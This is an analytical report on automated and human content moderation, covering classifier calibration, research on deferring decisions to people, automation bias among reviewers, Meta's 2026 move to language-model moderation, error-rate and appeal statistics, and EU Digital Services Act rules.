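All of this assumes that the score is a probability. Scores are calibrated if 74% of the messages that score 0.74 are abusive, and likewise at every other score. Many classifiers, including Perspective, aren't calibrated for the communities that use them.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the messages are abusive, and an operator uses it in a community where only 1% are. In the collection, a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that a message was abusive. In the community, the odds are 99 times lower, or 19 to 99, which is a probability of 16%. An operator who penalised the sender of every message scoring above 0.95 without review could be wrong about most of the messages just above that line. The correct band for human review on this classifier's scores runs from about 0.917 to 0.9995.

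An operator can correct the scores by having people label a random sample of messages from each score range and using the share they find abusive as *p*. The operator needs to update the labels when the classifier or the community's language changes.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

A language model's output contains several clues to whether its decision is reliable. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to combine them. Its inputs were the probability of the language model's chosen answer, that answer's lead over the runner-up, how widely the probability was spread over the top five answers, and the confidence the language model stated in words. Another input was whether the language model called a case inconclusive because evidence was missing or because the rule was unclear. This distinction is useful because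 a senior reviewer may be able to resolve a case with missing evidence, while an unclear rule needs rewriting.

The researchers tested this on 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They compared it with using one clue at a time. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on 900 decisions about the texts. These results are calculated from the paper's scores and counts, and assume that reviewers correct every error they see.

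| Cases chosen by | Reviews | Errors caught (of 150) | Errors caught per 100 reviews | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | – | 83.3% |
| Lead over the runner-up | 331 | 117 | 35 | 96.3% |
| All clues combined | 148 | 105 | 71 | 95.0% |

Combining the clues gained about 7.9 percentage points of accuracy per 100 reviews, compared with 3.9 for the best single clue. This is partly because the single clue sent more than twice as many cases to review, and cases lower in any ranking are less likely to be errors. The combined method also ranked cases better, rating a wrong decision as more doubtful than a correct one 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the single clue.

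The financial saving is much less impressive than the paper suggests. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 with the single clue to $38 with the combination. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the total and then also subtracts its cost. They assume that a review costs 64% as much as an undetected error. If the cost of one undetected error is the unit, the total is 150 with no review, 45 + 0.64 × 148 = 140 with the combination, and 245 with the single clue. Reviews save money only if more than 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong, and the combination is only just above that threshold.

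The method would probably catch fewer errors per review on live traffic. The researchers had balanced the test by removing many correct decisions, so the model got one case in six wrong. If it got one in twenty wrong, the same method would catch roughly 39 errors per 100 reviews.

For videos, the combination reduced GPT-4o-mini's reviews from 107 to 80, but it ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's doubtful cases worse than a single clue did. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their confidence but made it less reliable, so Bachar and colleagues left those results out. The models they tested are now old, and an operator using a current model would need to retrain the method on that model's mistakes.

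### Learning to defer

Sending a case to a person because the software is unsure makes sense only if the person is likely to do better. Learning to defer is a way of training software to take this into account. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, gives the quantity that such software tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = machine's loss on the cases it keeps + human's loss on the cases it hands over

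The training data contain the correct answers along with earlier answers from human workers, so the software can learn which kinds of message it and the workers each get wrong. It might handle a misspelt insult itself if it recognises such insults 80% of the time and the reviewers only 60%. If there are several reviewers, it can also choose which one to send a message to. This could help with slang and cultural references, which professional moderators at Snapchat named as common reasons for being unsure about a post.

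Moderators' accuracy is hard to measure because most platforms record the moderator's decision as the correct answer, so the data would show moderators making no mistakes. An operator would need a panel, or the players involved, to judge a sample of cases again.

The basic method also ignores the queue. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes it into account:

1. The software estimates how much harm its best automatic decision would do over the time that people are likely to see the post.
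2. It counts the posts of the same type already waiting for review.
3. It sends the new post to the queue only if the estimated harm, multiplied by a fixed weight, is greater than that count.
4. When a reviewer is free, the software picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long that type takes to review.

Under this rule, moderators can check mild insults on a quiet morning, but on a busy evening they see only more harmful cases. A fixed band can't adapt to the workload. Lykouris and Weng prove that relying only on software or only on people can cause avoidable harm in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under their rule, this harm grows at most with the square root of that time. The proof assumes that every human review is correct.

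They also point out that a classifier learns only from the cases people review. If it confidently passes a new insult as harmless, no reviewer sees the post and the classifier never learns to flag it. They propose reserving a place in the queue for posts whose labels the classifier would learn most from, even if an automatic decision on them seems fairly safe. An operator without such a system could give moderators a random sample of unflagged messages to review.

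### Which Call of Duty matches to monitor

Analysing voice chat takes a lot of computing, so a game company may also have to choose which players to monitor. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) tests a way to choose them in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. The software gains 1 point for finding toxic speech and loses a fixed amount each time it monitors a player for a match.

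Before each match, the software predicts how likely each player is to be toxic from eight facts, such as skill, recent reports and whether the player joined with friends. It adds a bonus if the prediction is uncertain, because monitoring unfamiliar cases improves later predictions more. It monitors the player if the total exceeds the cost of monitoring, and updates its predictions at the end of each day.

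Morrier and colleagues replayed a month of data with 207 million cases, each covering one player in one match. They compared the method with one that monitors players at random and keeps monitoring those it has caught before.

| Share of cases monitored | Toxic cases found by player history | Toxic cases found by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 30% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 66% | 85% |

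The gain is large, but the study counted players as "toxic" if ToxMod, the company's voice classifier, had flagged them. The method therefore learned to predict ToxMod's flags, including the wrong ones. ToxMod flagged players more often when they had joined with friends. Friends may be nastier to strangers when they play together, but they also tease each other. If ToxMod wrongly flagged teasing, software trained on those flags would keep monitoring groups of friends.

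The method doesn't make it practical to replace the software with human listeners either. ToxMod flagged only 0.037% of the cases, so even among the most promising 30%, which the method selected for monitoring, only about one case in 1,100 was flagged. The study is about where to run a classifier, and choosing cases for moderators would be a further step.

### Whether people correct the machine

Automation bias takes two forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People act on incorrect advice from a system, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. In moderation, these errors lead to wrongful penalties and missed abuse.

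People can limit automation bias by deciding in advance where they trust the software. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had 240 paid online workers write keyword rules for a classifier. If a worker chose the word "idiot", the system would act only on comments that contained "idiot" and that the classifier also labelled toxic. Some workers saw the classifier's output while choosing their words, and others wrote ordinary keyword rules without a classifier.

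The workers' rules made the classifier more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. Combining the two also beat keyword rules alone on Wikipedia, where the classifier had been trained, but not on Reddit. The measure somewhat favours this method because it doesn't penalise the system for abusive comments that match no rule.

Seeing the classifier's output also led some workers to choose worse rules. On Reddit, between 55% and 59% of workers who saw the output picked a common swear word that people there often use without hostility, compared with at most 30% of those who saw no classifier. Explanations helped people write rules faster but did not make the rules more precise. Adding a list of the classifier's most important words reduced precision on Reddit, apparently because people copied from the list.

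Written arguments can change people's judgements of individual messages. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 online workers to judge 100 tweets on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Some saw only a tweet, while others also saw an argument by GPT-3 that the tweet was hateful, an argument that it was not, or both.

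| Average rating | No argument | "Hateful" | "Not hateful" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled normal | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Tweets labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

People's judgments moved towards the explanation they read, even when it was wrong. The main result, that explanations caused people to misjudge roughly 20% of tweets, is less reliable. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority judgment of people who had read an explanation differed from that of three other people who had not. Some majority judgments would have changed anyway with a new group of three, and some of the changes may have been corrections.

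A label alone can also fail to help. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 online workers judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Workers in the comparison condition saw the conversation and a recommendation based on one demographic group's labels. They matched the majority view of a larger, mixed group 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. When workers also saw a trained model's prediction, accuracy was 48.2%, even though these predictions were the most informative of the aids offered. Short descriptions of relevant features that the recommendation had missed raised accuracy to 60.9%.

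Professionals may be harder to mislead. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words marked, for example as the target or the threat. In each third, 10% of the posts were harmless and another 10% broke the rules, and any explanations shown with these two groups were wrong.

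Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even when the explanation was wrong. With about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts in each condition, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect. But in every condition the screen said that someone had reported the post as potentially harmful, so the moderators were never entirely free of the machine's influence. The experiment therefore tests whether a wrong explanation reduces accuracy, not whether the initial flag does. It also counted a moderator's judgement as an error when it differed from the labels of paid online workers, although the moderators knew the policy much better.

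A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), reports similar results. It found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and in all four the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. Online workers paid by the task have little reason to check a plausible answer, and moderators with a quota may not have much more.

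The nearest evidence on how often staff accept wrong flags comes from advertising. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a company's reviewers checked AI-generated video ads for mistakes in how they showed a product. When reviewers couldn't see the software's findings, they marked 26% of scenes as wrong on average. When they could, the majority marked 58% as wrong. The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings, but only 46% were correct according to people who had labelled the scenes without seeing the findings.

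If those labels are right and apply equally well to the findings under review, reviewers accepted more than half of the wrong findings (at least 29 of the 54 in every 100 findings). The true rate could be lower, because people who work without help miss things. Reviewers accepted 90% of findings about garbled text, which is easy to verify once somebody points it out, but only 61% of those about a product's shape, colour, logo or markings. A flag for a misspelt slur is probably easy to verify too, but a flag for hostile intent is harder to verify and leaves more room for automation bias.

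### Language models as assistants to moderators

Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, suggest that language models can give moderators, besides labels, summaries of long conversations and draft explanations that cite the relevant policy. This could help a moderator review a player whose ten flags come from ten different matches. The moderator could see the target's request to stop, the messages that followed and the rule those messages may have broken, without reading hours of chat.

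In the Snapchat experiment, marking the relevant words saved moderators 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%, while quoting the rule in general terms saved no time. Afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the marked posts, and most said they consulted the general explanations only when in doubt. The saving may be smaller with a real model, since the researchers used human-made explanations and made only a fifth of them wrong. But it may be larger for a case spread over several matches, where a moderator has much more to read.

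Good suggestions can make people fairer as well as faster. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and merchants. People judging alone showed five biases towards the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced four of these and removed the fifth, but they also strengthened one bias and introduced another. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, based on real moderators' judgements, so the experiment shows the effect of high-quality advice but doesn't show what a language model would have advised.

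The main risk with a summary is that it leaves something out. A moderator who reads "player repeatedly threatened an opponent" may not learn that the two had been joking for an hour. Moderators can check a marked word quickly because the rest of the post is right there, but to check a summary they have to read the conversation it was supposed to replace. The Snapchat moderators stressed that they still needed to read the whole post for context. An assistant should therefore quote the important lines and link each one to the full chat, and moderators should read the surrounding messages before imposing a serious penalty.

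Explanations also shouldn't argue only for punishment. In the GPT-3 experiment, showing arguments for both sides kept average ratings almost the same as showing no argument. That prevents one-sided persuasion but doesn't make anyone more accurate. The detailed version averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it did not scroll far enough to read it all.

### Getting an independent judgement

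Hiding the score is the simplest remedy. The advertising study suggests that hiding it can greatly change what reviewers decide, but the study compared an average reviewer with a majority and can't show which decisions were better. Hiding all of the software's output would remove useful help, such as the location of a misspelt slur. A reasonable compromise is to show the conversation first, have the moderator record a decision, and only then reveal the software's answer. This takes longer, so an operator might reserve it for suspensions and bans.

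Another option is to show people the AI's evidence without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways to help people check factual claims. On cases where the AI was unsure, most assistance did not make people more accurate, but showing them the AI's search results and selected evidence did. Sending these cases to people also worked better than using the AI alone, and the evidence improved the combined result further. Factual claims are easier to look up than a sender's purpose, but Guo and colleagues found a similar benefit from relevant details when people judged toxicity.

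People also correct software less often when correcting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking data that software had extracted from emissions tables corrected fewer mistakes if they had to supply the right answer whenever they rejected the software's. People with a more favourable view of AI also missed more errors. If a moderation tool requires a written reason to overturn a flag but only one click to confirm it, busy moderators will probably confirm too many flags. The operator should make both decisions take the same effort.

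Operators also need labels that the software hasn't influenced, or they can't tell how accurate it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that online workers' labels on an ambiguous task shifted towards a language model's suggestions. Testing the model against such labels would make it look more accurate than it is. Operators can avoid this by having moderators label a sample of messages without seeing any score. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged messages, because knowing that every message was flagged could also influence the moderators.

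For severe penalties, a blind second review could prevent many mistakes. Suppose that 46 of 100 flags are correct, and a first moderator, who sees the software's label, accepts all of those and 29 of the wrong ones, as in the advertising example. Only 61% of the accepted flags are correct. A second moderator then judges the 75 accepted cases without seeing the label or the first decision, and misjudges 10% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. Both moderators would accept about 41 correct flags and 3 wrong ones. This would raise precision to 93%, but it would require 75 extra reviews and miss about 5 offences.

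None of these experiments tested such a system on abuse, and the calculation assumes that the moderators make unrelated mistakes. But two moderators who haven't seen the earlier conversation can easily both mistake a joke between friends for a threat.

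## What happened where companies replaced human review with AI

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would enforce its rules with "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on the outside firms that supply human moderators (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models, and names Accenture as one of those firms.

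Meta promised to switch to the new AI systems only where they consistently beat its existing methods. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and that people still make the final decision when a user appeals against having an account disabled.

Meta described promising early test results. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which a review team had caught. Another found twice as much sexual solicitation as the reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But none of these results were about insults, threats or harassment. A fake shop with very low prices and an odd web address is easier to recognise than a joke that has turned nasty.

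### From the staff cuts to the staff complaints

That spring, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says the cuts included people on the integrity teams, which deal with hate speech, harassment and disinformation. It is unclear how many of the 8,000 worked on moderation, and the figure presumably excludes contractors at outside firms.

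By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of a Financial Times report, adds that Meta planned to replace more than 90% of these requests for some types of content by the end of the year. For that content, at least, the change was much faster than "over the next few years" suggests. One insider told the newspaper that the models still removed harmless posts, or quietly made them harder to find, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

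In July, The New York Times reported on people who had lost their accounts, including Camille Hanson. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the appeal as automated. If so, that conflicts with Meta's statement from the same month that people make the final decision in such cases. Users can't easily check, because a refusal looks the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

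Athenia Rodney lost the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group she has run for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. If they posted such material, the software may have flagged the posts correctly but misidentified who was responsible. Rodney sent in identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

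Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about, so these cases are no evidence that language models judge worse than people. They are better evidence about appeals, because in both cases the user had explained the problem and the ban stayed in place. Constantin also reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition shows that many people are angry, but even a very accurate system could wrongly ban 60,000 people on platforms with billions of users.

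A Reuters investigation in August described a wider plan at Meta to replace staff with AI. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew it up in January and explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with AI agents taking over much of the daily work. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Zuckerberg abandoned a planned second wave of layoffs after a staff backlash and disappointing results from the AI. The plan covered employees in general, so its failure doesn't show that the moderation systems failed. But Meta planned cuts around abilities that its AI turned out not to have, which is a reason to want evidence that it is keeping its promise to test moderation systems first.

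Meta employees told The Guardian in November that moderation had become a "mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said some teams had half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee repeatedly tried to report a problem to certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said the AI missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected.

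These employees' claims about the AI's accuracy are weak evidence, because they were anonymous, gave no error rates, and had reason to dislike a change that was putting colleagues out of work. They are much better placed to know whether a team still exists. That matters because even an accurate AI makes some mistakes, and someone has to be able to reverse them.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

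In response to the Guardian, Meta said that in its tests the new systems make, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

"Mistakes" here probably means wrongful removals. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. The AI would then remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. That would be a modest improvement, with fewer wrongful removals and fewer misses.

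But a missed violation is also a mistake. Suppose the reviewers missed 300 violations and made 100 wrongful removals, for a total of 400 mistakes. A 13% cut in mistakes leaves 348. The AI finds 90 more violations, so it misses 210, and the other 138 mistakes must be wrongful removals.

| | Reviewers | AI, if only wrongful removals count | AI, if misses count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 900 | 990 | 990 |
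| Violations missed | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 138 |

On the second reading, the AI removes 38% more acceptable posts than the reviewers did, and Meta's statement is still true.

Meta also did not say how it chose the posts. A system can do well on a random sample, which is mostly easy cases, and badly on the posts that people report or argue about. An average over all rules could combine a large gain on scams with a loss on harassment, and an average over all languages could hide poor results in Arabic or Hindi. Meta gave no sample size or margin of error either.

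The results also depend on which humans the AI was compared with and who decided which answers were correct. Beating a contractor who has a few seconds for each post is easier than beating the experienced reviewers Meta uses in its tests before deployment. According to The Decoder, the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If reviewers with the same habits also supplied the answers counted as correct, the AI would score well by copying their mistakes.

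In November, Meta attributed the two figures to "the latest tests", but they are the same as in June. Meta had recently told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. It is therefore unclear which model the figures describe, or whether Meta repeated the test and got the same result.

Even if the 13% figure is right, users could end up worse off, because they also depend on appeals. Suppose human reviewers make 100 wrongful removals and appeals correct half of them, leaving 50. If the AI makes 87, appeals have to correct at least 43% of them to leave no more than 50. That could be difficult if a similar model reviews the appeals, since it may repeat the same errors.

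### What happened when Meta used less automation

Platforms also moved quickly towards automation in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an essay for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), York and McSherry (2026) argue that Meta in particular became less transparent that year and made it harder for users to get mistakes corrected. More figures are available for Meta's move away from automation in 2025.

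In January 2025, Meta's Joel Kaplan said that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The company restricted automated scanning mainly to serious violations such as terrorism and fraud. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, and by August it put the fall at more than 75% in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

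A company that removes less will also make fewer wrongful removals, as Social Media Today pointed out, so these falls don't necessarily show a large gain in accuracy. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report on platform transparency, cites a study by Digitalt Ansvar which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If removals fell as much in the United States, a 75% fall in mistakes would mean that each removal was hardly more likely to be correct than before.

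Scanning less also had a downside. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in early 2025. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the third quarter, its systems were finding and acting on 20% less bullying and harassment before anyone reported it. In 2025, Meta accepted more missed abuse in exchange for fewer wrongful removals, whereas it claims that language models should reduce both.

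### Error rates in Meta's own reports

In late 2025, Meta first published a worldwide figure for precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives this as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

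Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how Meta samples the content it has acted against and has people label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

The best published evidence in Meta's favour is that the share of Instagram removals that were wrongful fell from as much as 13% to about 8% while language models were taking over much of the review work. Older classifiers and human reviewers contributed to the same average, so the fall doesn't show that the models caused the improvement. But if the new systems had been removing acceptable posts on a huge scale, that share should have risen.

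Average precision across all languages can be high even when most removals in one language are wrong. York and McSherry cite leaked documents showing that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Suppose this means that only 23% of those deletions were correct, and that they made up 2% of all removals. Overall precision would still be 91% if 92.4% of the other removals were correct.

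The percentages also represent very large numbers of posts. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta prefers to give wrongful removals as a share of everything people post, which is less than 0.1%. That figure is accurate, but it would look good for almost any system. The precision figures cover only content, so they don't show how often Meta wrongly disables accounts.

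Precision doesn't count the violations that moderation misses. To track those, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules. In the first half of 2026, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models.

However, measured prevalence depends on who labels the samples. In late 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in how Meta trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta also announced in the report that AI would start helping to measure prevalence and that the results would appear in its next reports. If AI labels the samples, it might overlook the same violations as the AI that enforces the rules.

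### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Companies and appeal bodies often report how many decisions they reversed, but these counts may reveal little about errors. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. It receives appeals from 300 people whose posts it removed wrongly and 450 whose posts it removed rightly. The table compares careful review of these appeals, which reverses 80% of the wrong removals and 10% of the right ones, with hasty review, which reverses 20% and 2%.

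| | Careful appeals | Hasty appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 750 | 750 |
| Reversals | 285 | 69 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 38% | 9% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 2.9% | 0.7% |

The true error rate is 10% in both columns, and any percentage in the table that comes close to it does so by coincidence. The platform with hasty appeals looks much more accurate, but it leaves 940 wrongful removals in place, compared with 760 on the other platform. If a company's reversal rate falls after it automates appeals, the company may be making fewer mistakes or admitting fewer of them.

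Reversal rates from outside bodies can overstate how often platforms are wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, overturned the platform in more than three quarters of the decisions in its first report. Users won some of these by default because the platform had not sent the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The people who bring such disputes also tend to be those who feel most strongly that the platform was wrong.

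The centre also hears complaints about content that platforms refused to remove. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it overturned 70% of refusals to remove reported hate speech, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. An independent reviewer therefore disagreed with many of the platforms' refusals, which a platform would never discover if it counted only appeals against removals. The 70% figure is not the platforms' error rate across all hate speech reports, and the differences between platforms don't show that TikTok is worse than YouTube, since users may bring different kinds of cases against each.

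### What European law requires and what outsiders can check

The EU's Digital Services Act allows platforms to remove posts or suspend accounts automatically, but it sets rules for what they must publish and how they must handle complaints.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation. The report must state what the software is for, how accurate it is, its "possible rate of error" and the company's safeguards. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. These duties address several gaps in Meta's 13% claim. But the act doesn't define an error, so two companies can measure different things, and the language breakdown doesn't cover Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Very small companies are mostly exempt.

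Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, for free, about a removal or suspension. Decisions on these complaints must be supervised by qualified staff and must not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". It is less clear how much a person has to do. A reviewer who sees the AI's conclusion and has ten seconds to confirm it may satisfy the wording, but experiments on automation bias suggest that such a reviewer would often approve mistakes.

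The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so these rules should protect them. Meta told them they couldn't request another review, but Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook and Instagram and accepts disputes about accounts suspended in the previous six months. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, and the centre accuses them of obstructing its attempts to review suspended accounts.

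Game companies may have weaker duties because Article 20 applies to platforms that make users' content available to the public, and messages that only a player's teammates can read may not count as public. A company could still follow the same rule voluntarily, at least for bans.

When a platform restricts a post or account in the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires it to tell the user why and whether it used automation. Online platforms must also send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database, so anyone can count how many removals a company attributes to software. The database doesn't include the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to check whether the removals were right.

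Company reports can also be hard to interpret. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) warns that some of its data could not be limited to Facebook. Researchers can study missed violations by collecting public posts and checking which violations stay up, as Tonneau and colleagues did on Twitter. Wrongful removals are harder to study because the removed content is no longer public. An independent auditor would need a random sample of removed posts and disabled accounts, with enough context to judge each one again.

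### Whether players trust the systems they report to

Automated systems still depend on users to report what the software misses, and people may stop reporting if they think nobody will act. For *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026) surveyed 98 players about the reporting systems in multiplayer games and interviewed 19 to explore the reasons behind the answers. In the survey, players said which behaviour they would report, what punishment they expected and how far they agreed with statements about their motives.

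Players reported others partly for revenge and partly to improve the community, but often doubted that a report would achieve either. Their trust depended on the developer's reputation, whether they could see what happened to a report, and whether the company seemed to share the community's idea of bad behaviour.

The survey participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and all of them had used a reporting system. Their average age was 28.5, and 62 of the 98 had played games for more than ten years. The survey therefore excluded players who had never reported anyone, and who may trust these systems least. The study is too small to estimate how many players distrust reporting, and it measured beliefs rather than whether companies ignore reports. It is more useful for explaining what would help. A company could tell players when it has acted on their reports,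 which costs little and works whether a person or a program made the decision.

Yin and colleagues also discuss using players as reviewers instead of staff or software. In the team game *League of Legends*, the Tribunal system let players judge reported cases as a jury. According to earlier research they cite, people were keen to take part, but some struggled with the system or went beyond their role.

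Published evidence about Meta's human moderators is more limited and comes mostly from a few anonymous employees who spoke to journalists. No survey has measured how common their complaints are. Researchers could survey moderators about how often they see the AI's answer before deciding, how long they have for each case and whether they can reach someone who can reverse a ban.

### How much to leave to people

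Meta's main arguments for automation are volume and speed. A model can read posts at any hour, and Meta can move capacity to another language when a crisis breaks out. The company says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Its AI support assistant typically responds in under five seconds. Speed matters with harassment because removing a threat two days later does little for someone who has already read it.

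Speed is riskier when software can change accounts as well as answer questions. Constantin reports that hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. A system that quickly restores a wrongly banned user's access could also quickly give access to a thief with a convincing story.

Meta also argues that AI can take over repetitive reviews of graphic material. This is a strong argument, because the work can seriously damage people's mental health and often pays badly. EFF accepts it but points out that the people who label training examples for the AI have to look at similar material. Many of the moderators spared this work will also lose their jobs. Cost is another motive. The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year, although Meta says its reason is quality, not cost.

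EFF wants software to flag and prioritise cases while people interpret context and handle the sensitive ones. It also wants companies to disclose when they use automation, to audit it for bias in neglected languages and conflict zones, and to have human moderators decide every appeal promptly. The demand on appeals goes further than the EU's rule, which lets software handle most of an appeal if qualified staff supervise it. EFF also opposes laws that would in effect force companies to automate.

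The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, is more hopeful about language models. It thinks they could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages that companies have neglected. In March, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Board's co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, also warned about sarcasm, humour and coded language. It asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight.

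On 1 October the Oversight Board announced that it was preparing guidance for the whole industry. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites comments on questions such as when a model should pass a case to a person and how outsiders should audit the model. The board has had early access to Meta's new system, but the access is confidential, so other researchers can't yet check what the board saw. The board is also reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

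Meeting EFF's demand for human appeals may be less expensive than it sounds. Meta's counts of false positives and its precision figures together imply at least 490 million removals in the third quarter of 2025. If users appealed 5% of them and a person spent three minutes on each appeal, the work would take about 1.2 million hours, or about 2,600 full-time reviewers for the quarter. Facebook alone had about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. If more people appealed or cases took longer, Meta could start with disabled accounts, where a mistake can put someone out of business.
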